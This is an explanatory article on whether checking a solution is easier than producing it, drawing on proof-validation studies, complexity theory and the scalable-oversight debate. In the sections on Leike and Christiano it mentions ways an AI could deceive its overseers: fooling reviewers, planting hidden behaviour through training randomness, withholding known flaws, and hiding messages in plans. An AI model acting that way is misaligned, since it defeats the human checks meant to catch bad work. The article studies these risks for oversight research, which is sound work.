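# Whether checking a solution is easier than producing it for human checkers

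## What checking and producing a solution involve

Producing a solution means finding it and writing it down without having seen one. Checking means deciding whether someone else's solution is right. Teachers, journal referees and auditors all check work, and people commonly assume that this is easier than producing it. Researchers in mathematics education, psychology and computer science have studied whether it is, and in what sense.

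The question matters in practice because developers train and supervise AI systems partly by asking people to judge what the systems produce. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described two curves. One is the difficulty of the tasks AI can attempt, which rises as AI improves, and the other is the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, which stays the same. At some point the curves cross, and people can no longer reliably judge the AI's work. If checking is easier than producing, people could still supervise some work that they could not do themselves, but otherwise supervision would start to fail at about the time it is most needed.

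### Scalable oversight

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not do, or could not judge unaided. The term's focus has shifted from people's limited time to their limited competence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is concerned with systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a task that involves both problems, which is to work out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. A lawyer could check the result but might need days, while someone without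 legal training might still be unable to judge it with unlimited time.

In most proposed methods, the AI searches for flaws and the person makes a smaller judgment. In Leike's example, a language model writes an entire code base. People are poor at finding bugs, so a second model points to a suspect line and gives an input for which that line behaves incorrectly, and the person only has to confirm the bug. In debate, another of these methods, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. *Oversight*, a textbook chapter published by the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, states that such methods are viable only if verification is easier than generation.

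Bowman and colleagues recommend a design called sandwiching for testing a method before AI surpasses the experts. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than a specialist. Non-specialists then try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and at the end specialists judge how well they did.

*Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a problem that ordinary comparisons of checking and producing leave out: when developers train a system on human approval, the errors that survive are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A checker who is good at catching students' mistakes may therefore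 be worse at catching the mistakes that remain after such training. Another paper from the institute, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), lists "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

Bowkis and colleagues also distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. They class proving a mathematical result as crisp. Much of the evidence about human checkers comes from mathematics, so it mostly concerns the favourable case, in which a right verdict exists and specialists can agree on it.

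### Answer checks and reasoning checks

Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school mathematics contest from around 1960 that asked for the factors of 8,051 within five minutes, with no calculator. The straightforward method is to try each prime in turn up to the square root of 8,051, which is about 90. Twenty-two primes fail before 83 divides evenly. Pomerance was confident of finishing the divisions in time, but spent the first couple of minutes looking for a cleverer method, started dividing too late and missed the problem. One such method is to write 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), the factors are 83 and 97.

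Someone who is given the two factors can check them with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051, without the divisions or the trick. This is an answer check, which tests only the final answer. A lucky guess therefore passes, and so does a right answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out.

A proof has nothing like this to test. Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. The conclusion is already known, so the checker only has to check the argument. Suppose a student writes that every odd number has the form 2k + 1, so the sum of two odd numbers is (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even. The algebra is correct, but the proof fails because using the same k twice makes the two numbers equal. The argument covers 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 but not 3 + 5. A correct proof needs a different letter for each number: (2j + 1) + (2k + 1) = 2(j + k + 1).

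Finding that flaw requires a reasoning check, which means judging whether each step follows and whether the steps together establish the conclusion. Researchers in mathematics education call this proof validation when the solution is a purported proof. Recalculating each line would not have been enough, because the checker had to notice a case that the lines left out.

In discussing university mathematics, *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between "bounded" and "unbounded" checks. A bounded check confirms a result with little effort and without reconstructing it. For example, a student who could not have solved an equation can still substitute a proposed solution into it to see whether the two sides balance. Unbounded checks include deciding whether a proof step is valid or merely plausible, and whether a mathematical model suits the situation it describes.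 Osano argues that these checks require roughly as much skill as producing the work, and often more, because avoiding a plausible mistake is easier than spotting one. Osano supports this argument with other people's studies rather than new measurements, but it identifies where the disagreement lies.

Many solutions allow both kinds of check, and it matters which one a person uses. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, point out that a correct final answer is necessary for a correct solution but not sufficient, since AI systems are known to reach right answers through wrong steps. They collected 200 solutions that AI models had written to recent olympiad-level problems, more than three-quarters of them open-ended, and hired mathematically trained annotators to mark every step. Even though the annotators had the official solutions, the work took over 500 hours, including several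 rounds of review. That is about two and a half hours per solution, while one of the models needed at most fifteen minutes to write one.

### Three meanings of "easier"

People who say that checking is easier may mean that it takes less time, succeeds more often, or requires less competence, so that someone without the training to solve the problem could still judge a solution. Checking proposed factors of 8,051 is normally easier than finding them in all three senses. The multiplication takes seconds, hardly anyone gets it wrong, and it requires only school arithmetic.

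Checking a solution can take less competence than producing it but more time, or less time but similar competence. A person who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², can find the factors 83 and 97 in a few seconds. A child who has only just learned long multiplication might need a minute or two to confirm them. In specialist work, a referee may read in a week an argument that took a colleague a year to produce, but the referee must also be a specialist.

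People can also be faster at checking solutions than at producing them without being clearly more accurate. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked 195 US adults each to solve three school mathematics problems and to grade nine solutions to other problems. Three of the nine were sound, three had a wrong answer, and three had the right answer but flawed reasoning, for instance because the researchers had removed an essential step or shuffled the order of the steps. Participants solved 80.8% of the problems. They correctly graded 83.1% of the sound solutions, 80.3% of those with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with right answers but flawed reasoning. They did little better than chance when a step was missing. Grading took significantly less time than solving.

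If checking a solution is only faster than producing it, an expert can check more AI output in a day. People can supervise work they could not do themselves only if checking also takes less competence.

### Two kinds of error, and the effect of guessing

A checker can accept a flawed solution (false acceptance) or reject a sound one (false rejection). In the study by Sun and colleagues, participants falsely rejected about 17% of the sound solutions. They falsely accepted about 20% of those with wrong answers and about 25% of those where only the reasoning was flawed. For anyone supervising AI, false acceptance is usually the more dangerous error, since it lets bad work through, whereas false rejection wastes good work. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, because a checker could bring either one to zero by rejecting or accepting every solution.

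A checker's overall success rate also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect work. Of the 1,860 steps that Pandit and colleagues had marked, 58% were correct, so a checker who marked every step correct without reading it would have been right 58% of the time. They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect steps. Marking everything correct scores 50% on this measure whatever the mix. This mattered when they tested AI models as checkers, because the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct.

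Success rates at checking and producing also cannot be compared directly, because guessing helps checkers more. When sound and flawed solutions are equally common, a checker who guesses at random gets half the verdicts right, but random guessing rarely produces a valid proof or the answer to a word problem. A rough correction assumes that a checker knows the verdict in some fraction k of cases and guesses in the rest. The success rate is then s = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2s − 1. By this estimate, a checker who is right 75% of the time knows the verdict in only half the cases, and one who is right 50% of the time may know nothing.

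Correcting for guessing makes the adults in Sun and colleagues' study look worse at checking than at solving. Six of every nine solutions they graded were flawed, so rejecting everything would have scored 67%. Their balanced accuracy works out at about 80%, almost the same as their 80.8% at solving. But if graders either know the verdict or toss a coin, as the simple model assumes, 80% means that they knew the verdict about 60% of the time, while luck can have added very little to their solving score. The 60% is only indicative, because real graders also have hunches and partial knowledge. It is clearer that raw percentages overstate how well people check.

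A yes/no verdict can also be right for a bad reason, as when a checker rejects a flawed proof by objecting to a step that was correct. Asking the checker to locate the error rules out many of these lucky verdicts. Pandit and colleagues tested AI checkers on both tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of about 90% when judging whether a whole solution was correct, but 71% when it had to identify the first wrong step. Studies of people that record only the verdict may similarly overstate how well people check solutions.

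Even a fairly good checker can approve mostly bad work if most of the work submitted is bad. Suppose a person judges 80% of sound solutions and 80% of flawed ones correctly, and receives 100 solutions to a very hard problem, of which 10 are sound. The person accepts 8 of the sound solutions and 18 of the 90 flawed ones, so fewer than a third of the accepted solutions are sound. If the producer were right more often, and 90 of the 100 solutions were sound, the same person checking with the same accuracy would accept 72 sound solutions and only 2 flawed ones.

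### Three views

Leike and others hold that checking is generally easier than producing across many domains, and they often cite NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An opposing view is that checking multi-step reasoning takes much of the competence needed to produce it, because the checker has to supply the warrant for each step (the often unstated principle that justifies it). A third view is that the answer depends on the form of the solution and the help available. A novice might be able to check a solution with a certificate (extra information that reduces the check to a short routine) or an assistant who points to the flaw, but not without such help.

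## The case that checking is easier

The main argument for this view is that producing a solution usually requires a search, whereas checking one does not. "Easier" here means faster, or taking fewer steps. Suppose a problem takes eight steps to solve, with ten options at each step. That makes 100 million possible paths. If only one is right, and a person can't tell whether a path is right until reaching its end, trying one path per second could take more than three years. Someone given the right path has only eight steps to check. A ninth step would make the search ten times longer but add only one step to the check.

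Producing a proof is harder than checking it because, at most points, many steps are valid but few of them help. The producer has to choose among these steps, while the checker only has to confirm that each chosen step is valid. With ten options at each of eight steps, a producer who could tell immediately whether each step was right would need at most 80 trials.

Skill also narrows the gap, because a trained person ignores most of the options. If only two of the ten at each step look worth trying, 256 paths remain. If the right move is always obvious, producing the solution takes the same eight steps as checking it. The argument is therefore strongest for problems that are hard even for the people who can solve them.

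### P and NP

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has a precise version of this comparison. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of size n, the number of steps grows no faster than nᵏ for some fixed k. For n = 100, n² is 10,000. By contrast, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to choose a group from 100 objects, so trying every group would take far too long.

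NP is the class of yes/no problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given a certificate. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time routine V that takes a question x and a proposed certificate c. V must accept at least one c of length polynomial in the size of x when the answer to x is yes, and reject every c when the answer is no. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes P as "easy to find" and NP as "easy to check".

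The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of someone at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). No one knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if someone supplies a list of 300 names as a certificate, a computer only has to look up whether the people in each of the 44,850 pairs are friends.

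Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve a problem quickly can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. No one has proved whether every problem in NP is also in P. Konstantin Kakaes reported in Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* on December 3, 2026 that the question was still open, although researchers generally think that P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI had just released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the problem, but these do not settle whether P = NP. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to live to see a proof.

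A proof of P ≠ NP would establish that for some problems no method finds the answer in polynomial time on every input, even though a computer can check a yes-answer in polynomial time. It would not establish this for every problem in NP, since NP includes everything in P. It would also leave largely open how hard these problems are on the inputs that people care about. Fortnow points out that programs could work well on practical problems even if P ≠ NP, and that if P = NP, the method could still be too slow to use. Most importantly, the result would cover only problems in NP, whose yes-answers are quick to check by definition.

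### When the claim is that no flaw exists

A checker often wants to know that something is absent, and there may be no short proof that it is. For example, it is easy to prove that some group of the numbers −7, −3, −2, 5 and 8 adds up to zero, because −3, −2 and 5 do. If the 5 is changed to a 6, no group adds up to zero, but no single group shows this. The straightforward way to confirm it is to go through all 31 possible groups, and each extra number roughly doubles the work.

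The class co-NP contains the problems whose no-answers have short certificates. Asking whether a program is free of bugs is often similar. One input on which the program fails proves that the answer is no, but a yes-answer covers every input, and there may be billions. Most researchers doubt that every problem in co-NP also has short certificates for its yes-answers, but this is another open question.

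Some claims that something is absent are quick to check. Given the factorisation 8,051 = 83 × 97, a checker can show that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 80 by confirming the multiplication and that both numbers are prime, without trying every possible factor. A checker can also rule out invalid steps in an eight-step argument by checking all eight. Absence can be hard to check when a flaw could be anywhere in a very large space, such as the inputs to a program or the cases that a proof is supposed to cover.

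### Leike's claim

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied the principle far beyond formal problems in the December 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike's plan was for AI systems to do most of the research on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend, while people concentrated on evaluating that research. This saves effort only if evaluating the research is easier than doing it. Leike argues that it probably is, citing examples from many other fields.

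Several of Leike's examples come from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match although few of them could play at that level, and they would have little reason to watch if they couldn't tell. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend much less effort judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it, and a company whose judgments were no better than chance should lose out to its competitors. The AI researcher Jason Wei adds in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but checking that the site works is quick.

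These examples concern competence as well as time, since most spectators and buyers could not do the work at all. They are mostly answer checks. A spectator reads the score, and a website visitor sees whether a photo loads, without judging how the players or engineers achieved it. Leike also gives an example where the result itself is hard to check. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether a pill contains what its label claims without expensive laboratory equipment, and poor products often flood the market.

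For research, Leike relies on an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently judged the same papers. Leike estimates that such a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write; four three-hour reviews take 12 hours. The committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for an oral or spotlight presentation.

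The experiment is good evidence that reviewing is much faster than research, but weaker evidence that reviewers are right. If each committee accepts about a quarter of submissions, two committees that chose at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so 77% agreement is only modestly better than chance. Two committees can also agree because they overlook the same mistake. The reviewers are machine-learning researchers, so their agreement does not show that someone who could not have written a paper can judge it. Leike limits the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

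Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution independently. In the talk on supervising AI, Leike calls this prospect "rough and also weird". The argument makes it plausible that specialists can recognise good work by other specialists, though they might also accept much work that is persuasive but mistaken.

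The essay also lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some encrypted data contains one. Leike also expects deliberately misleading work to be harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden behaviour in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. Finally, code is easier to check largely because reviewers can run it. Leike concedes that if reviewers dare not run code because they suspect it is dangerous, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

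Critics consider deception the central problem. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an online discussion of Leike's plan, objects that selecting research strategies that look promising to human reviewers also rewards strategies that fool them. A counting argument supports the same concern, but it cannot establish how often a particular producer would fool a particular checker. The argument is that among all possible ten-page proposals, few would look good to a given reviewer, and far fewer would also be good. The same count applies to proposals by human authors, some of whom do good work, and the result is the same however skilled the reviewer is.

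Bowkis and colleagues say that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is more mixed, saying that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

### Christiano's argument from delegation

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defends the principle without relying on P and NP. He does so in an exchange with researcher John Wentworth beneath Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Christiano thinks most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and it is easier for people to tell that software is useful to them than to write it. These cases bear directly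 on whether people can hand work to AI, because they already involve handing work to someone else.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth doubts that everyday delegation goes so well, and predicts that a close look at the goods in an ordinary house would show most of them to be bad in ways their owner had not noticed. A badly placed desk and screen can give someone a sore neck hours later, and the cause is not obvious. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws when buyers do not know what to look for.

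A commenter on that post replies that Wentworth is attacking the claim that checking is easy, when the claim at issue is that checking is easier than producing. An owner who overlooks a chair's faults may still be much better off than someone who has to build a chair. This is a fair defence of the comparison, and it explains why people keep buying things they cannot fully judge. Wentworth answers that the comparison is not enough for AI. If people's survival depends on even one hard-to-check property of a system, they cannot safely leave the work of aligning it to others, so checking has to be reliable however hard producing is.

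### Wentworth's halting argument

Wentworth's objection in the earlier post is theoretical. NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would support only the claim that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy. People who have thought about P and NP tend to conclude more broadly that checking is generally easier than finding. Wentworth calls the narrower version "rather a less impressive claim", and then gives a problem for which checking is harder than finding.

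Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running for ever, is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. The checking task is to decide whether any program that someone might submit halts, and no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a perfect checker, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of the verdict. If H returns "halts", D loops for ever, and if H returns "never halts", D stops, so H is wrong about D either way.

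Even very short programs can be hard to judge. A few lines of code can check the even numbers above 2 in order and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. The program halts only if such a number exists, a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742 and that mathematicians could not answer for more than two centuries.

Several commenters point out that the two tasks in Wentworth's example are not matched. The producer needs only one program and can pick a simple one, while the checker has to handle every program. Checking would be easy if the checker received only simple programs, since a program with no loops and no calls to itself always halts. Wentworth replies that the mismatch is realistic when the producer may be an adversary, because the checker cannot choose what to check. Someone who wants to deceive the checker will look for cases that the checker gets wrong.

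### Sending work back and asking for proof

Christiano's first answer is that a buyer need not judge every possible submission. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. Confirming its height would take very precise instruments, but the buyer can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts can return any program if they can't tell whether it halts. The buyer rejects some sound work this way but accepts flawed work less often.

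This works if the producer can supply a clear solution and the buyer notices when a solution is unclear. Wentworth's adversary would attack the second condition by submitting a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. Christiano accepts that this could happen, but expects that someone could point out the trick, and the buyer would then no longer find the program obviously fine.

That expectation rests on another of Christiano's claims, that a correct report of a flaw is easy to confirm even when the flaw is hard to find. An attacker can hide a weakness in one place while a defender has to look everywhere, but the defender's disadvantage largely disappears once someone has named the place. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for writing harmful programs that appear innocent, and reports that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. In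 software, if the buyer cannot follow the explanation of a weakness, the person reporting it can also demonstrate it by breaking into the system.

Wentworth is not persuaded by the lack of counterexamples, because people would mostly fail to notice any flaws that they could not recognise even when shown them. Wentworth adds that juries are unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often cannot tell when one lawyer has correctly exposed a fault in another's case. Another commenter answers that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions from the court. Christiano suggests looking for intermediate cases, in which confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out takes an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours, or requires considerable expertise. This is the more useful suggestion, because it turns the dispute into something researchers can measure.

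Other commenters argue that the producer in the halting example should also have to show that the program halts, and that the checker can refuse any demonstration that is too hard to follow. If a program stops after 5,000 steps, the producer can state that number, and the checker can run the program that long to confirm it. *The P versus NP Problem (2022)*, the official description of the prize problem, draws a parallel between NP and the wider class of problems to which halting belongs, since a computable checking relation defines both. The difference is that NP limits the length of the certificate, whereas a program might halt only after more steps than anyone could ever run.

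A second example in the thread has the same structure. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but no one knows a fast way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also provides the factors, the check becomes quick. In such cases, checking is hard because the checker lacks a certificate, such as the factors, which the producer can often supply. A formal proof serves as a certificate for reasoning, and a computer can check it line by line.

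Asking for a proof does not help when no one can state exactly what the proof should establish. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* imagines a buyer who wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values. An AI might provide a purported proof that one fridge is best, but a buyer who does not fully understand those values could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about them.

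One commenter on Wentworth's halting post argues more generally that, for any fixed question, checking need not take longer than producing, because the checker can ignore the submission and run the producer's own method. The same reasoning places P inside NP. The claim is correct about computing time, but it assumes that the checker has the producer's method and can use it, which is not true of a novice. It also applies to answers more than to arguments. A mathematician who proves a theorem afresh learns that the theorem is true, but may still not know whether the submitted proof is sound.

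### Finding one flaw and ruling out all of them

A later commenter in the same thread describes a gap in Christiano's point about reported flaws. Suppose an AI assistant reports a problem in some code, people confirm and fix it, and the cycle repeats until the assistant has no more problems to report. Each confirmation is easy, but people want to know whether the final code does what they intended, and their only evidence is that the assistant has stopped reporting problems.

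Suppose a program has 20 flaws, the assistant finds each one with probability 0.9 independently of the others, and people correctly confirm and fix everything it reports. On average two flaws remain, and the chance that none remains is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The result would be worse if the assistant tended to miss the same flaws as the people it was helping, or if it had an incentive to withhold some of the flaws it found.

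In complexity theory terms, the claim that a piece of code has a flaw has a short certificate (a short proof that is easy to check), but the claim that it has no flaws often does not. Another commenter gives the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Even when there is no hidden message, people who are shown the plan can't easily confirm that.

Leike acknowledges in the talk that an assistant may miss some problems, and proposes building up supervision in levels. People begin with tasks they can judge alone, then use an assistant trained on those tasks to help them judge harder ones, and so on. At the second level, people could accept research that has no flaw they could confirm if someone pointed it out. This is again a claim that something is absent, so it depends on an assistant that reliably finds such flaws when they exist. Leike calls knowing when to trust the assistant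 one of the core difficulties.

The seriousness of the gap depends on how much harm a missed flaw does. Christiano argues that useful delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, which is all that society achieves against fraud. That seems right where people can repair the damage and try again, as with most software. Bowkis and colleagues worry that this may not be possible in alignment research, where an undetected error could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous AI system. AI agents would then have to do the research reliably the first time.

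### The cost of judging a step

The search argument also assumes that judging each step takes a small, fixed amount of effort. This assumption is justified in the definition of NP, because the routine V is the same for every certificate and a machine can follow it without understanding the problem. Looking up whether two Facebook users are friends is such a step, and a patient person with no training could do it 44,850 times.

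Steps in solutions written for people often differ from a machine's steps. A proof may contain the line "by symmetry, we can assume that a is smaller than b", which would count as one of the eight steps. To judge it, the reader has to know what kind of symmetry the author means and check whether swapping a and b leaves the problem unchanged. An experienced mathematician may do this in seconds, while a novice may not realise there is anything to check. Being given the right path spares both of them the other 99,999,999 paths, but the argument rests on a count of machine steps, which doesn't measure what a person must know to judge each one.

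## The case that checking reasoning takes much the same competence

When a written proof leaves something out, the reader has to supply it, which takes some of the skill needed to write proofs. The mathematics educators Annie Selden and John Selden begin with this point in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003). Authors write proofs for an idealised reader, but real readers vary widely in what they know. A checker may have to recall definitions, find and interpret other theorems, work out the principle behind an unexplained step, and build subproofs (short proofs of steps the author took for granted). The check is often much longer and more complex than the written proof.

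Writing a proof in turn depends on checking it, since people check parts of a proof as they write and usually finish by checking the whole. Selden and Selden conclude that writing a proof and checking one each entail the other. Their argument is about the competence these activities require rather than the time they take.

They concede that producing a proof generally requires thinking of more diverse ideas at the right time. A reader can also go mostly from the first line to the last, whereas an author often has to think about the end before working out the middle. Their view is therefore compatible with checking being somewhat easier. The subproofs that a reader builds are normally much shorter than the whole proof, so a person could be skilled enough to check a proof but not to write it.

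### One theorem and four arguments

Selden and Selden studied how students check proofs of a single theorem: for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. They took four arguments that students had submitted in an earlier take-home test. Only argument (b) is a proof. Its author supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so that n has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and squares both:

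(3k + 1)² = 9k² + 6k + 1 = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1

(3k + 2)² = 9k² + 12k + 4 = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

In both cases n² is one more than a multiple of 3, so it is not a multiple of 3. Therefore n² can be a multiple of 3 only if n is.

The student who wrote argument (d) begins with a positive integer n such that n² is a multiple of 3. The next line is "Then n = 3m", where m is a positive integer. The student then calculates n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²), adds that this breaks down into 3m times 3m, and concludes that m is a multiple of 3.

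The algebra is correct and the first line is a proper start, but the second line is wrong. If n² is a multiple of 3, then n² = 3m for some m. The student has instead written n = 3m, which is the conclusion the proof was supposed to reach. The final remark about m is also wrong, because if n is 3, m is 1. The student probably meant n² rather than m. With that correction, everything from the second line onwards proves the converse of the theorem, that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is n².

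A reader could redo all the algebra without noticing this. To notice it, the reader has to apply the definition of a multiple to the second line, look for a justification, and see that only the theorem itself would provide one. The reader must also know that a statement and its converse are different claims, and that a direct proof of this theorem has to start by assuming that n² is a multiple of 3 and end by concluding that n is too. Selden and Selden call this required beginning and end a proof framework.

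A more experienced reader might test the argument by changing every 3 to a 4. The theorem then becomes false, since 6² = 36 is a multiple of 4 but 6 is not. Argument (d) reads just as smoothly with 4s, so it can't prove the original theorem. Argument (b) fails where it should, at the new case 4k + 2, because (4k + 2)² = 4(4k² + 4k + 1) is a multiple of 4. The test takes only a minute, but the reader has to think of it, so checking a proof, like producing one, can depend on having the right idea at the right time.

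The other two arguments fail in different ways. In (c), the student writes n² = 3x, rewrites it as n × n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n. The conclusion follows, because a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the student doesn't give this reason. Selden and Selden think filling this gap would amount to proving the theorem. In (a), the student treats odd and even numbers separately, which has no obvious connection with multiples of 3, and makes several algebraic errors.

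### Eight students check the arguments

Selden and Selden interviewed eight undergraduates at a US state university who were a few weeks into an introductory course on proofs. Four were mathematics majors and four were training to teach mathematics in secondary schools. In an interview of about an hour, each student first tried to prove the theorem, then read the four arguments one at a time while thinking aloud, and then reread them together. Students could answer "unsure" until the end, when the interviewer asked for a definite verdict on each argument.

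| Argument | Status | Correct first verdicts (of 8) | Correct final verdicts (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Odd and even cases | Flawed | 4 | 5 |
| (b) Supposes n is not a multiple of 3 | Sound | 5 | 8 |
| (c) Leaves out the key step | Flawed | 4 | 6 |
| (d) In effect proves the converse | Flawed | 2 | 7 |

At first the students judged 15 of the 32 cases correctly, which Selden and Selden report as 46% and compare with chance. That comparison is a little harsh, because nine of the other 17 answers were "unsure". When students gave a verdict, they were right 15 times out of 23, or 65%. But all eight wrong verdicts accepted a flawed argument rather than rejecting the sound one.

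By the end, 26 of the 32 verdicts (81%) were correct. Three of the four arguments were flawed, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 75%. The students did better than that comparison suggests, because all eight accepted the valid argument, (b), and they rejected the flawed ones in 18 of 24 cases, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. The six errors were again all false acceptances.

Most of the errors the students noticed were local, such as a misused symbol in (a). They seldom commented on an argument's overall structure. One student wrote that (d) was a proof and the easiest of the four to understand. Another spent 15 minutes on (a) and decided it was a proof apart from a minor notation problem. When the interviewer asked how they read proofs, the students said they went slowly, checked each step and made sure everything had support. Their descriptions sounded competent, but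 their first verdicts suggest they could not reliably do this.

Selden and Selden attribute much of the improvement to the interviews. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, answered general questions about proofs and kept asking them to explain their thinking, without revealing which arguments were sound. One student first said that (d) was a proof, spent some time improving its wording, and then remarked that its author had shown something about m but not about n. After 30 seconds of silence, the student said it was not a proof. Selden and Selden could not trace this insight to anything specific the interviewer had done.

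### What the students' own proofs add

Only two of the eight students managed to prove the theorem before reading the arguments, and they were also the only two who said that (d) showed the converse. This fits the view that checking draws on the same competence as producing. However, trying to produce a proof could also mislead a checker. One of the two made a false start before succeeding, and later wrongly thought that (a) contained the same mistake.

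The final verdicts fit the view less well. Seven students rejected (d), including at least five of the six who had failed to prove the theorem. The student with the pencil, one of those six, correctly objected that the author should have started from n² = 3m. Students who could not prove the theorem could therefore find a real flaw in an attempted proof, at least with a patient interviewer beside them.

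The study also illustrates the concession about ideas coming to mind at the right time. Before trying to prove the theorem, all eight students received a sheet of facts. It included the main idea of argument (b), that a number that is not a multiple of 3 has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. Six students still could not build a proof, but all eight eventually recognised (b) as one.

A study of eight students from one course, judging arguments for one theorem, can show how checking goes wrong but not how often. Large surveys of school students are a better source for success rates. The 32 judgments are not independent, since each student made four. No comparison group reread the arguments without an interviewer, so the prompting, the extra time and having seen all four arguments could each have caused some of the improvement. Only two students proved the theorem, so the link between proving it and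 spotting the converse could easily be a coincidence.

### Supplying the missing warrants

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) divide checking a step into three tasks. The reader has to notice that the step needs a warrant, infer the warrant the author had in mind, and judge whether it is true. Suppose someone argues that √n grows without limit because √(n + 1) is always larger than √n. The premise and the conclusion are both true. The unstated warrant, that a sequence whose terms keep rising must grow without limit, is false, because the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keeps rising but never reaches 1. A reader who checks only whether each statement is true will accept the argument.

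Students often seem to read in that way. In an experiment by Alcock and Weber (2005), 13 undergraduate mathematics majors judged a flawed proof in real analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits. Weber (2008) reports in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* that six of the students (46%) rejected the proof, but only two (15%) did so for a legitimate mathematical reason. Weber adds that most of the students did not infer and check warrants.

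Weber then watched eight mathematicians, all active in research, check the Seldens' four arguments and up to four harder ones while thinking aloud. The arguments were all in number theory, which was not any of the mathematicians' research field. Seven of the eight first worked out an argument's structure, mainly by looking at what its author had assumed, and then checked the individual lines. All eight rejected (d). One did so on reaching the second line, because the argument's author had assumed the conclusion.

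Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a statement that they could judge. They accepted the statement immediately on 122 occasions, rejected it on 20 and could not decide on six. On the other 77 they hesitated and then found a reason to accept it. These 77 cases, most of them from the harder arguments, are the best evidence of what a competent checker adds to the text:

- In 15 cases the mathematician built a subproof that would have been acceptable in a written proof with minor changes.
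- In 33 cases they gave an informal reason based on the properties of the numbers involved, without working out the details.
- In 19 cases they relied on examples, for instance by looking for a counterexample and failing to find one.
- The remaining ten reasons fitted no category.

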